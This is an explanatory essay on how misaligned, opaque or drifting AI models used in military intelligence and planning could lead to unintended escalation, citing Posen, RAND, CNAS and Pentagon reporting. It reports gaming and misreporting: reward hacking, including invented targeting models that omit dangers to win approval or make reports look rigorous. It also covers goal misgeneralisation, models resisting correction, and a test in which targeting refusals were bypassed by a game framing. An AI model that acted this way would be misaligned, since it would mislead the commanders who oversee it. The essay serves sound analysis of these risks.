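# How opaque, misaligned or drifting AI models could cause inadvertent escalation of armed conflict

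## What inadvertent escalation is and how a model could cause it

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately takes an action that it does not expect the other side to see as crossing a threshold, and the conflict grows in intensity or scope as a result. The idea dates from the Cold War, when strategists feared that a conventional war in Europe could turn nuclear even though neither superpower wanted it to. Interest has revived because armed forces now use general-purpose AI models to analyse intelligence, plan operations and advise commanders. A fault in such a model could mislead someone with the authority to use force, and the opposing government would see the resulting attack without knowing that a fault had led to it.

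RAND, an American research organisation, studied escalation for the US Air Force after uncontrolled escalation in a war game surprised players and organisers. By the definition in its monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a conflict escalates when it becomes fiercer or wider and in doing so passes a threshold that matters to at least one participant. Participants can disagree about which thresholds are significant, so a state can escalate a war without knowing it.

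Two invented countries, Aster and Borea, are already shelling each other across a border. If Aster bombs Borea's capital in the hope that the shock will end the war, the escalation is deliberate, because Aster knows it is crossing a line. If Aster destroys a radar station to protect its aircraft, unaware that Borea also relies on the station for warning of a nuclear attack, the escalation is inadvertent. If an Asterian pilot misreads a map and bombs a town that was never on the target list, the escalation is accidental, because nobody in authority intended the attack.

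Both kinds of unintended escalation, inadvertent and accidental, have happened. RAND cites Korea in 1950 as an inadvertent case. United Nations forces pursued the beaten North Korean army northwards, Washington considered and dismissed the chance of Chinese intervention, and China sent in its army. Historians long supposed that the advance towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked China's decision. Later research in Chinese records suggested that the threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south, so scholars were still revising their view of where it lay decades after the war. In the accidental case, German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities. The two kinds also need different remedies. A threat can deter a government from a step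 it is weighing up, but not from one whose significance it has failed to notice. The remedy for inadvertent escalation is therefore to know where the other side's thresholds lie. Accidents call for training, reliable equipment and clear orders.

The case that matters most for AI, a commander acting on a false report, fits none of the categories neatly. RAND notes that deliberate escalation in response to a false report of attack resembles accidental escalation in some ways. Suppose Aster's analysts wrongly report that a Borean frigate is about to fire, and Aster sinks it. Aster meant to sink the ship and knew that doing so was serious. But it did not expect Borea to see the attack as unprovoked, because it believed Borea had made the first hostile move. Since Aster misjudged how its act would look, the case is closest to inadvertent escalation. If software had fired on the frigate without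 an order from anyone in authority, the escalation would have been accidental.

### Posen's three causes, and what AI adds to them

The standard account comes from Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who set it out in an article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and then in a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). In his main scenario, NATO is fighting a conventional war against the Warsaw Pact and attacks Soviet air-defence radars and, in the Arctic, Soviet ballistic-missile submarines. Each operation makes ordinary military sense, but together they look to Soviet leaders like preparation for a nuclear first strike, because they weaken both the Soviet warning system and the Soviet ability to retaliate. The leaders might then use their nuclear weapons for fear of losing them, even though no equipment has failed and nobody has disobeyed an order.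 It is not obvious how a government should respond to this danger. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025), a formal model of deterrence, finds that a state which takes the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation into account may need to spend either more or less on conventional forces.

Posen names three causes. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) asked what AI would change about each.

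One cause is the security dilemma. In the best-known account of it, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argues that with no authority above states to protect them, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Johnson argues that AI makes it worse by improving conventional weapons and sensors to the point where they might find and destroy another state's nuclear forces. For example, a state may buy better tracking software to defend its fleet, but its rival may see the software as a tool for hunting missile submarines. The rival's belief about whether the tool would work matters more than whether it would, and Johnson notes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI. Digital systems that forces depend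 on are also tempting targets, which gives each side a reason to strike the other's first.

The fog of war, an idea that goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, is confusion about what is happening in a conflict. It makes a campaign harder to control, makes defensive moves harder to tell from offensive ones, and feeds the fear of surprise attack. Johnson mostly expects AI to add to this confusion, though better early-warning systems might cut false alarms and might help Beijing, for instance, to tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one. Officials receive more data than they can absorb, some of it disinformation that AI tools have made easy to produce, and leaders under pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. Johnson gives the example of the 2019 crisis in Kashmir, when false stories and doctored images spread through Indian social media and fed calls for retaliation against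 Pakistan. A real terrorist attack had set off that crisis, however, so it is hard to say how much the rumours added, and Johnson calls the effect of such techniques in a nuclear crisis "empirically untested".

Offensive doctrine is the remaining cause. Armed forces often plan to win a conventional war by striking headquarters, radars and communications early and deep in enemy territory. If the same headquarters also controls nuclear weapons, the plan threatens those weapons too, whether or not the planners intended it. Johnson argues that AI makes such strikes faster and more precise, and leaves the victim less time to work out their purpose. *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), a study of the risks around Russia's war against Ukraine, treats the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces as a separate cause. Such mixing is common. A 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation from the Stockholm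 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the examples of Russia's Iskander launcher, which can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites, which detect both kinds of attack.

In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson concluded that Posen's causes remain valid in an age of AI. That seems right, but the evidence is Cold War theory and a handful of incidents, and the theory explains why a state would misread an act better than it explains why the act happened. Johnson treats AI mainly as something that makes weapons faster and rumours more plentiful, and says little about the possibility that a system's own output is wrong. A footnote lists the relevant properties: brittleness (a tendency to fail on unfamiliar inputs), "black box" features, bias, machine speed and vulnerability to attack. These properties need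 fuller treatment because language models have moved into staff work since 2021.

### Models, agents and decision support

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. For example, it may query a database and use the results to choose its next query. A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions to a person who formally decides. The terms overlap, since a frontier model can run as an agent inside a decision-support system. Many decision-support systems contain no language model, though *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a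 paper on the different military technologies called AI, notes that other types of system may include one for a particular function.

SIPRI sorts military decision support into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive functions. In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs lorries leaving a missile base. Descriptive software matches the image with intercepted radio traffic and produces a line of text stating that twelve launchers have left their garrison. Predictive software estimates the chance that they are moving in order to fire. Prescriptive software ranks possible responses, such as continuing to watch, dispersing aircraft or striking. A commander picks one and units carry it out. A single AI agent could perform all three functions without a pause, and an agent with access to a weapon, a jammer or a hacking tool could also carry out the response.

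*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models in a simulated military crisis, groups AI systems by how much authority they have: a chatbot that advises people, a system that suggests courses of action but cannot execute them, and an agent that may act alone. Public debate has focused on machines that act alone, and so has official policy, at least in the United States. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or gives a commander a ranked list of options.

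Yet commanders most want to use AI in advisory positions. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes particular interest at the operational level of war, where commanders must combine a lot of information quickly and lives depend on the result. SIPRI observes that even when software recommends nothing, the layout and phrasing of its output can push a reader towards an escalatory conclusion. For example, the same photograph could be reported as "twelve launchers have left their garrison" or as "twelve launchers have deployed", which sounds more threatening.

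### The argument in four premises

The claim that a faulty model could bring about a clash no government intended needs four things to be true:

1. A model influences a decision on the use of force.
2. Its output is seriously wrong.
3. People do not catch the error before they act.
4. The other side takes the act as deliberate and answers it.

If any one of them fails, war cannot start this way. None requires a model that plans to start a war or can fire weapons itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe, likewise argues that escalation could emerge from interactions between automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond.

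An output can be "seriously wrong" in two ways. It can be false about what the other side is doing, as with a frigate that was never going to fire, or about how the other side will react. A planning model might rate a reconnaissance flight as harmless when the rival regards that airspace as the approach to its nuclear bases. A commander who relied on that rating would repeat the mistake of 1950. SIPRI thinks predictive systems are reliable for physical events, such as where a missile will land, but much less reliable when they infer intentions from actions. Human analysts also find intentions hard to infer, which makes the error harder to spot.

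AI systems predict from patterns in data and always have some chance of failure, according to the CSET brief *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023). Three suspected faults, illustrated here with invented examples, could make errors more frequent or push them in one direction. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of objectives other than those its developers or users intended. A model rewarded in training for sounding certain might still sound certain about launchers when it has only one blurred photograph of them. Synthetic data is training data produced by a simulator or another model. If a simulator never includes routine exercises, a model trained on its data might learn that launchers leave their garrison only to fire. Agent drift is a gradual departure from instructions during long operation, without retraining. An agent ordered in January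 to flag every unconfirmed report might have stopped doing so by March.

Opacity is the inability of engineers, users or adversaries to tell from a system's workings why it produced an output or what it will do next. It makes false outputs harder to detect, though it does not cause them. Engineers may miss a fault before the model enters service, and an analyst who cannot see what a conclusion rests on has little to check it against. SIPRI links this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and adds that people can fail to check even a system they fully understand if the decision is urgent or the data complex. After a strike, the attacking government may be unable to explain why its system identified a threat. If it blames a software error, the other side has good reason to doubt that explanation and no way to test it.

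### An invented calculation

A made-up example shows how the premises combine, though nobody has measured the real figures. Suppose a nuclear-armed country's forces produce 100,000 AI-assisted intelligence reports a year, and one in 1,000 is seriously false. That makes 100 false reports. People miss the error in one of every 20, which leaves 5. Commanders act on one in 10 of those against a nuclear-armed rival, or 0.5 a year, and the rival responds with force to one in 50 of those acts. The result is 0.01 exchanges of force a year, or one a century, each still far short of nuclear war.

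The estimated rate of clashes is proportional to each input, so if any one of the fractions were ten times larger, the estimate would rise from one clash a century to one a decade. Since a guess at any of these fractions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate of one a century is not evidence of the real rate. The exercise is useful because it shows which quantities somebody would have to measure.

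The multiplication is exact if each fraction describes only the cases that got through the previous step, such as the share of false reports that are missed, then the share of those missed errors that are acted on. Such figures would be very hard to collect. An analyst could realistically obtain only separate averages, such as an error rate from testing, a detection rate from exercises, and a guess about the rival from history. Multiplying those assumes that the rates vary independently, and in a crisis they do not.

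This is because a crisis affects all of them at once. Events look less like the training data, and the adversary may be jamming sensors or planting deceptions, so more reports are false. Staff have minutes instead of days, so they catch fewer errors. Forces are on alert, so a report that would have led to a telephone call in a quiet month can lead to a launch. The adversary is also on alert and expects an attack. CSET argues more generally that technical failures in a crisis could interact with strategic and human factors and lead to miscalculation.

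If the four averages stay the same but 5 per cent of the year's reports fall in a crisis, when each rate is four times its average, then each rate in calm periods must be about 84 per cent of its average.

| Invented figures, per year | Averages multiplied | Calm: 95,000 reports | Crisis: 5,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously false | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Error missed | 5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Acted on against the rival | 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
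| Answered with force | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.128 |

The total is now about 0.13 clashes a year, or one every seven or eight years, although none of the averages has changed. Almost all of that risk comes from the crisis. An observer who watched only the calm months would expect one clash in two centuries, so a good peacetime record is weak evidence of how the same system will perform in a crisis. Sharing a model raises the risk further, because two reports from the same system may agree only because they contain the same error. An officer could then mistake the second report for independent confirmation of the first.

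One of these rates, the chance that the rival answers with force, might well fall in a crisis. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are highest. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and the United States did not retaliate. If a crisis quadruples the first three rates but halves the chance of a forceful response, the total falls to about 0.02 clashes a year. Restraint on that scale removes most of the extra danger, but the total is still twice the figure calculated from the separate averages.

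## How much influence states give to models

American forces use frontier models to analyse intelligence, so the first premise, that a model influences decisions on the use of force, already holds to some degree. The extent of that influence is hard to establish because governments announce their plans for AI but rarely disclose what a model contributed to a particular strike. Most of the public evidence comes from orders, court rulings and officials' remarks to reporters.

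### What American forces use, and what they plan

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by the company Palantir, in which analysts used Anthropic's model Claude to sort and assess intelligence. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has now stopped using Claude and has had to move to other models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that Maven itself had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, though his department was in court against Anthropic, which gave him a reason to say so. He also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, because that model might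 fall behind its rivals. Relying on one model also makes shared errors more likely.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to track their own units and possible targets, and to divide those targets among thousands of strikes. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or over 350 a day. These strikes cannot all be attributed to language models, because "AI" here includes older kinds of software and Singer gives no breakdown.

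Models also have a less visible influence through ordinary staff work. One official told Vincent that subordinates must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. A model may therefore have shaped a briefing even if the commander who reads it has never used a chatbot. Another official complained that the Pentagon's in-house platform, GenAI.mil, was so limited that four hours' work on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Claude. This official could not build agents on the platform, although in July a Pentagon task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them. Access evidently varies widely between offices.

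The plans go much further. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set them out on 9 January in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, widely known as the AI Acceleration Strategy. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, uses it to order the armed forces to become "AI-first". One project, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and leading models available to all three million personnel at every level of classification, though in September Vincent still described GenAI.mil as a new, unclassified tool.

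In the strategy, Hegseth tells the department that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, but if he means what AI researchers mean by it, the Pentagon is accepting some misalignment to move faster. The sentence may be only a slogan, since it comes in a passage about adoption rates and sets no technical standard, but other orders in the strategy also put speed first. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" need removing, and gives a monthly board the power to waive requirements that are not set in law. A unit that receives a new model 30 days after release will have had little time to learn how the model fails on military tasks.

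Announced plans are poor evidence of use. Agent Network's first deadline, six months after the strategy, was only for a demonstration. But some plans are carried out quickly. In January, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) described Grok's arrival on classified networks as planned, and by September Michael was comparing its speed with that of its rivals on Maven.

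### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic lost its place in Maven because it would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". After months of failed negotiations, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which shut it out of military contracts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation to be unlawful retaliation and saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously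 Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

Neither of Anthropic's conditions covered sorting foreign intelligence, the use that matters most for inadvertent escalation. Claude was doing this inside Maven while the two sides argued about autonomous weapons. Anthropic justified one condition by saying that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons, but an unreliable model can also mislead an analyst. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used records that The Intercept had sued to obtain, and found that OpenAI, Google and xAI also had close relationships with the military.

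The dispute also showed that a model can be hard to remove. The Pentagon planned to remove Claude by the end of August but missed the date because the model was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting. If engineers discovered a serious fault during a crisis, commanders probably could not replace the model in time and would have to choose between using it despite the fault and doing without it.

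A test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, suggests that models' own safeguards would do little to restrict military use if suppliers' contracts no longer restricted it. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), researchers asked frontier models to pick out people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied, and no automatic filter blocked a request. When a model refused, the researchers could nearly always get it to comply by telling it that it was playing a game. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets, and many marked a school in Minab, Iran, that an American strike had hit in February. The researchers did not ask models to make the decision to strike, because models typically refuse to. Most of the drone scenes used generated images, and the researchers did not measure accuracy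 or reproduce the way American forces work. The test is therefore evidence about whether models will take part in targeting, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in an operation.

### What is known of China

Singer describes a Chinese programme of "intelligentization", which includes decision aids for rapid attacks, AI-coordinated drone swarms, and a network that combines data from land, sea, air and space units. The evidence is mostly about intentions. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the People's Liberation Army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is somewhat reassuring, though an army is unlikely to publish tenders for its most secret projects. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, cite a review of Chinese procurement documents that found sustained interest in detecting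 American ships and satellites. This is conventional work, but some American satellites also give warning of nuclear attack.

Singer observes that China's leaders also want central control, with machines that carry out Beijing's orders. This makes a self-directing arsenal unlikely, but a faulty model could still misinform the people who give the orders.

### Why nuclear launch is the least likely route

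Governments have been most explicit about keeping humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists France and Britain, along with the United States and China, as having made such a commitment. An American defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and in July 2026 a Senate committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

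Other governments would struggle to verify that a state keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons, so the self-interest of leaders is a better reason to believe it. Singer argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily to keep human control because neither would have considered the alternative. Elected leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch. Horowitz adds that leaders dislike any arrangement that limits their options during a crisis.

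Another obstacle is the lack of training examples, since there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. Developers would have to invent them, and could not know whether the model would respond sensibly to a real attack. The model would also have to withstand an enemy feeding it false data, which Singer notes has proved very difficult.

These promises cover the decision to launch but much less of the information behind it, so a president could keep every one of them and still base a launch decision on a model's mistake. The Senate committee left out a separate proposal to keep AI away from nuclear targeting. In their foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' work, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the think-tank head Philip Reiner write that policy keeps AI out of launch decisions even as AI spreads through the sensing, warning and decision-support layers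 of nuclear command.

### Early warning, intelligence, targeting and advice

In early warning, a model would search radar and satellite data for signs of a launch. Horowitz sees a benefit, because faster detection could give leaders more time to think. But a government that trusts the system might put fewer officers on watch. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a malfunction. That system used no machine learning, but a state that had removed its watch officers would have no one on watch to question a false alarm.

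A model used for intelligence analysis has influence long before anyone discusses using force. Suppose it summarises 400 intercepted messages in one paragraph and leaves out the three that describe the enemy's movements as a military exercise. An analyst shortens the paragraph, a general reads one line of it, and a minister hears that the enemy is mobilising. Each of them has used their own judgement, but on facts the model selected.

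Conventional targeting decisions involve fewer people and require less senior approval than decisions to use nuclear weapons. A regional commander can order an attack on a radar station or a ship without passing through nuclear safeguards. Commanders also make far more of these decisions. If a model has labelled a nuclear-warning radar as ordinary air defence, a commander could make the same mistake as Aster in the earlier example.

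The last way models could influence states is by predicting how an adversary will react. One practitioner whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed feared overconfidence among leaders who use AI for these predictions. No government is publicly known to have gone to war based on such a prediction, so the concern is still theoretical. The evidence is strongest for intelligence analysis, where officials have confirmed that they use models.

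### Horowitz's argument about second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the more confidence a state has in this ability, the less likely it is to bring AI into its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. A state can rely on slow, human procedures when it is sure its submarines will survive, but it may prefer a fast, unreliable machine to no retaliation at all if it fears losing its nuclear forces in the first half hour of an attack.

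Suppose, using invented figures, that an automated system would raise the chance of retaliating after a surprise attack from 95 to 97 per cent in a state with well-hidden submarines, and from 30 to 80 per cent in a state with a few dozen land-based missile launchers. The gain is 2 percentage points for the first state and 50 for the second. If both states think an attack equally likely and consider a mistaken launch equally bad, the second could rationally accept a risk of mistaken launch 25 times as high.

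North Korea looks like the second case. Horowitz names it, along with Pakistan, as a state that might be tempted to automate, but it may not do so. A mistaken launch would probably lead to the destruction of the North Korean state, and its ruler has at least as much reason as Xi to keep the decision in his own hands. He could also reduce his vulnerability by building more launchers or hiding them better. A model that helps to interpret warning data seems more plausible than one that fires weapons, because it would give him more time and leave the decision to him. But that model might well be unreliable, since a poor and isolated state has fewer sensors and less data with which to train and check it. The states with the strongest motive to rely on AI could therefore also have the least reliable systems.

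Soviet and Russian history offers a partial test of the argument that states give machines more influence over nuclear weapons when they doubt their ability to retaliate. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Scholars disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. The Soviet arsenal was enormous, so fear for the leadership's survival may have mattered more than the number of weapons. Russia's more recent interest in an uncrewed nuclear torpedo fits the argument less well, because Horowitz attributes it to Russia's inferiority in conventional forces rather than to doubt about its ability to retaliate. He calls the matter an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer.

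The argument has two further difficulties. First, AI can itself change how confident a state feels in its ability to retaliate. If Pakistan came to believe that Indian drones and software could follow its mobile launchers, it would lose confidence even if it still had all its missiles. Horowitz doubts that such tracking would allow a disarming strike, because launchers move before weapons arrive and the ocean is hard to search and communicate in. But a frightened government might not share his doubts. Second, the argument applies only to nuclear forces. The United States has great confidence in its ability to retaliate, yet it is rapidly putting AI into conventional operations. In a clash with a vulnerable state, it might carry out a faulty strike that the other state interprets in a dangerous way.

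### The sceptical case and the reply to it

Singer thinks researchers have spent too much effort on the idea of AI starting a nuclear war. Models often choose to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises, and headline writers assume that a leader has handed the decision to a machine or would follow its advice blindly. Singer finds both implausible. He also argues that armed forces have no military need for AI in nuclear war. They want it to find moving targets repeatedly over a long campaign, whereas nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. The war with Iran involved heavy use of AI, but he knows of nothing linking the decision to fight or the conduct of the war to the scenarios in those simulations.

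Horowitz adds that armed forces want their systems to work and test them strictly, and that tired or angry people make lethal mistakes that software might prevent. On this view, AI does not by itself shift the nuclear threshold, the point at which a government would use nuclear weapons, and leaders would cross it for the same political reasons as before. This is persuasive about launch decisions, but the point about testing is weaker now that Hegseth has told the Pentagon to clear away obstacles in testing.

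The reply is that leaders can wrongly come to believe the enemy has crossed the threshold, even if the threshold itself has not changed. Singer accepts much of this and concludes that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war. He mentions hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact), deliberate deception, and weapons that leave less time to decide. He notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them.

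He is less convincing when he says that no leader would follow a machine against their own judgement. Leaders form their judgement from briefings, and if a model helped write the briefing, that judgement may not conflict with the model's advice. How much this matters depends partly on automation bias. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest early in a technology's life, when people believe it works better than it does. Later they may trust it too little, until experience corrects their expectations. Under Hegseth's timetable, new models enter service during the period Horowitz considers most dangerous.

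### What practitioners think

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed American national security practitioners between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and received 111 completed surveys. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Each respondent could claim $150 for taking part. The project was supported by a partner, the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on building superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

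The survey asked people to rank their concerns about integrating AI into the military. The leading concern, which 62 per cent placed in their top three, was that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can control. Unintended escalation through system failure ranked lower, behind autonomous lethal weapons and the loss of America's technological lead. When asked where AI offered the military most, 73 per cent chose cyber defence and 61 per cent chose intelligence analysis. Fifty-four per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 per cent expected it to reduce that risk.

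Respondents could also choose which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not autonomously control nuclear command and communications | 89% |
| AI does not start military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
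| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support is almost unanimous where states have little wish to use AI, and falls to just over half for autonomous weapons, which they are actively developing. All but the last of these lines restrict what a machine may decide or do by itself. None would stop a model from giving a person a false report to act on. Yet among the 42 respondents who answered a separate section on nuclear weapons, 62 per cent put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among the three greatest risks, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure. Half thought the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits, while 21 per cent took a positive view.

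The survey measures opinion, and its sample does not represent American officials. People who already worry about AI were probably more likely to accept an invitation and to pass it on to colleagues who share their concern. All respondents were based in the United States, so the results do not cover views in Beijing, Moscow or Islamabad. Respondents also saw the answer options in a fixed order, which can favour those near the top. A gap as wide as that between 96 and 56 per cent would probably remain without these problems, but a difference of two or three points between neighbouring rows means very little.

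## Objectives that differ from what was intended

The second premise is that the model's output is seriously wrong, since otherwise its influence over a decision does no harm. Often the cause will be ordinary unreliability, with which armed forces have long experience. In 1991 a timing error in the software of an American Patriot missile battery made it miss an incoming Scud, and 28 American soldiers died at Dhahran. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment for national security, treats these as failures of reliability rather than misalignment. The Patriot failed to achieve a sound objective, whereas a misaligned system may pursue the wrong objective very competently.

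The difference between an unreliable system and a misaligned one matters most when the system improves, because the same upgrade can make the first safer and the second more dangerous. Suppose an unreliable program built to find missile launchers detects 70 of every 100, and an upgrade raises that to 95. A misaligned program built for the same job has learned to mark anything that emits a radar signal, including the radars that warn of nuclear attack. The same upgrade lets it mark 95 of every 100 warning radars instead of 70.

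CNAS adds that testing can miss misalignment, because a model with the wrong objective may behave correctly in every situation the testers try. Errors caused by misalignment are also more likely to build on one another. An unreliable planning tool may fix a mistake at the next step, but a misaligned one keeps working towards the wrong goal and may resist correction.

A commander who receives a false report cannot tell whether unreliability or misalignment produced it, and the immediate danger is the same. The cause matters for what to expect next, because unreliability should shrink as models become more capable, while misalignment shrinks only if developers succeed in reducing it, as they sometimes do. CNAS notes that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were especially prone to cheating on tasks, and that both companies' later models were more capable and misbehaved less. When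 Hegseth accepts "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, he is partly relying on this progress continuing.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when a system scores well on its training measure without doing what the developers wanted the measure to capture. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers wanted a robotic arm to grasp an object. People judged its attempts through a camera, and training reinforced the movements they approved. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked on screen as if it were holding the object. Training steadily improved this unwanted behavior even though the people judged honestly and the training process worked as designed.

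In a hypothetical military example, Aster wants a model to prepare files on targets that are worth striking and safe to strike. Training involves no real strikes, so the developers cannot measure safety. Instead, they reward the model whenever a reviewing officer approves a file. Officers tend to reject files that mention complications, such as a radar that also warns of nuclear attack. Files that happen to omit these complications are approved more often, so training makes the model more likely to omit them. The approval rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent, and Aster's managers conclude that the model is improving.

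The officer bases approval on what the file contains and could miss a danger that it leaves out. Adding a second officer who reads the same file would not help much, because the model has learned to produce files that satisfy their readers. Someone would have to check the raw intelligence. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an essay from a Canadian peace research group, warns that a military agent which optimises a stand-in measure could ignore rare situations or learn to deceive its evaluators. A radar with two roles is an example of such a rare situation.

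The way developers now train frontier models makes reward hacking more likely. Until late 2024, most of a model's abilities came from learning to predict text, which did not directly reward it for finishing a task. Since then, a growing share of progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each success, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that passes its checks. CNAS points out that this training strengthens any method that scores well, including loopholes, and also favours ways of avoiding detection. In intelligence analysis, for example, checking whether a report looks rigorous is much easier than checking whether it is right, so a model may learn to make its reports look rigorous whether or not they are right.

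### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also learn the wrong goal when its training measure is sound. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to cross an obstacle course and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped obstacles as skilfully as before, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand edge. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions.

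As a hypothetical military example, suppose Aster trains a planning model on simulated wars against insurgents and small states, and rewards it for ending the fighting quickly on good terms. In every simulated war, destroying the enemy's headquarters early brings that result, so a model that has learned "destroy the headquarters" scores as well as one that has learned "end the war". When Aster then faces Borea, whose headquarters also controls nuclear missiles, the model recommends striking that headquarters on the first night. Posen feared that NATO's generals would plan much the same thing. CNAS describes the general risk as systems trained for tactical success without regard for strategic stability or escalation.

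Fixing reward hacking requires a better measure, whereas the coin agent needed more varied training, with coins in the middle and on the left. Armed forces lack the examples to provide such varied training for wars between nuclear powers. CNAS suspects that hidden misalignment is more likely to surface in war, where events often differ from the training data, than in civilian use.

### Putting a price on war

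A planner can make a bad choice without cheating if its objective leaves out something important. For example, Aster might have to choose between two strikes. Strike A gains 10 points of military advantage and carries a 5 per cent risk of a wider war. Strike B gains 7 points and carries a 0.1 per cent risk. A planner scored only on gains picks A. But if a wider war would lose Aster 1,000 points, the expected value of A is 10 minus 50, or −40, and that of B is 7 minus 1, or 6. The planner correctly maximised the objective its developers gave it, but that objective didn't include the risk of a wider war.

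The obvious repair is to include the cost of war in the score, but someone has to choose the number.

| Cost assigned to a wider war | Value of strike A | Value of strike B | Best option |
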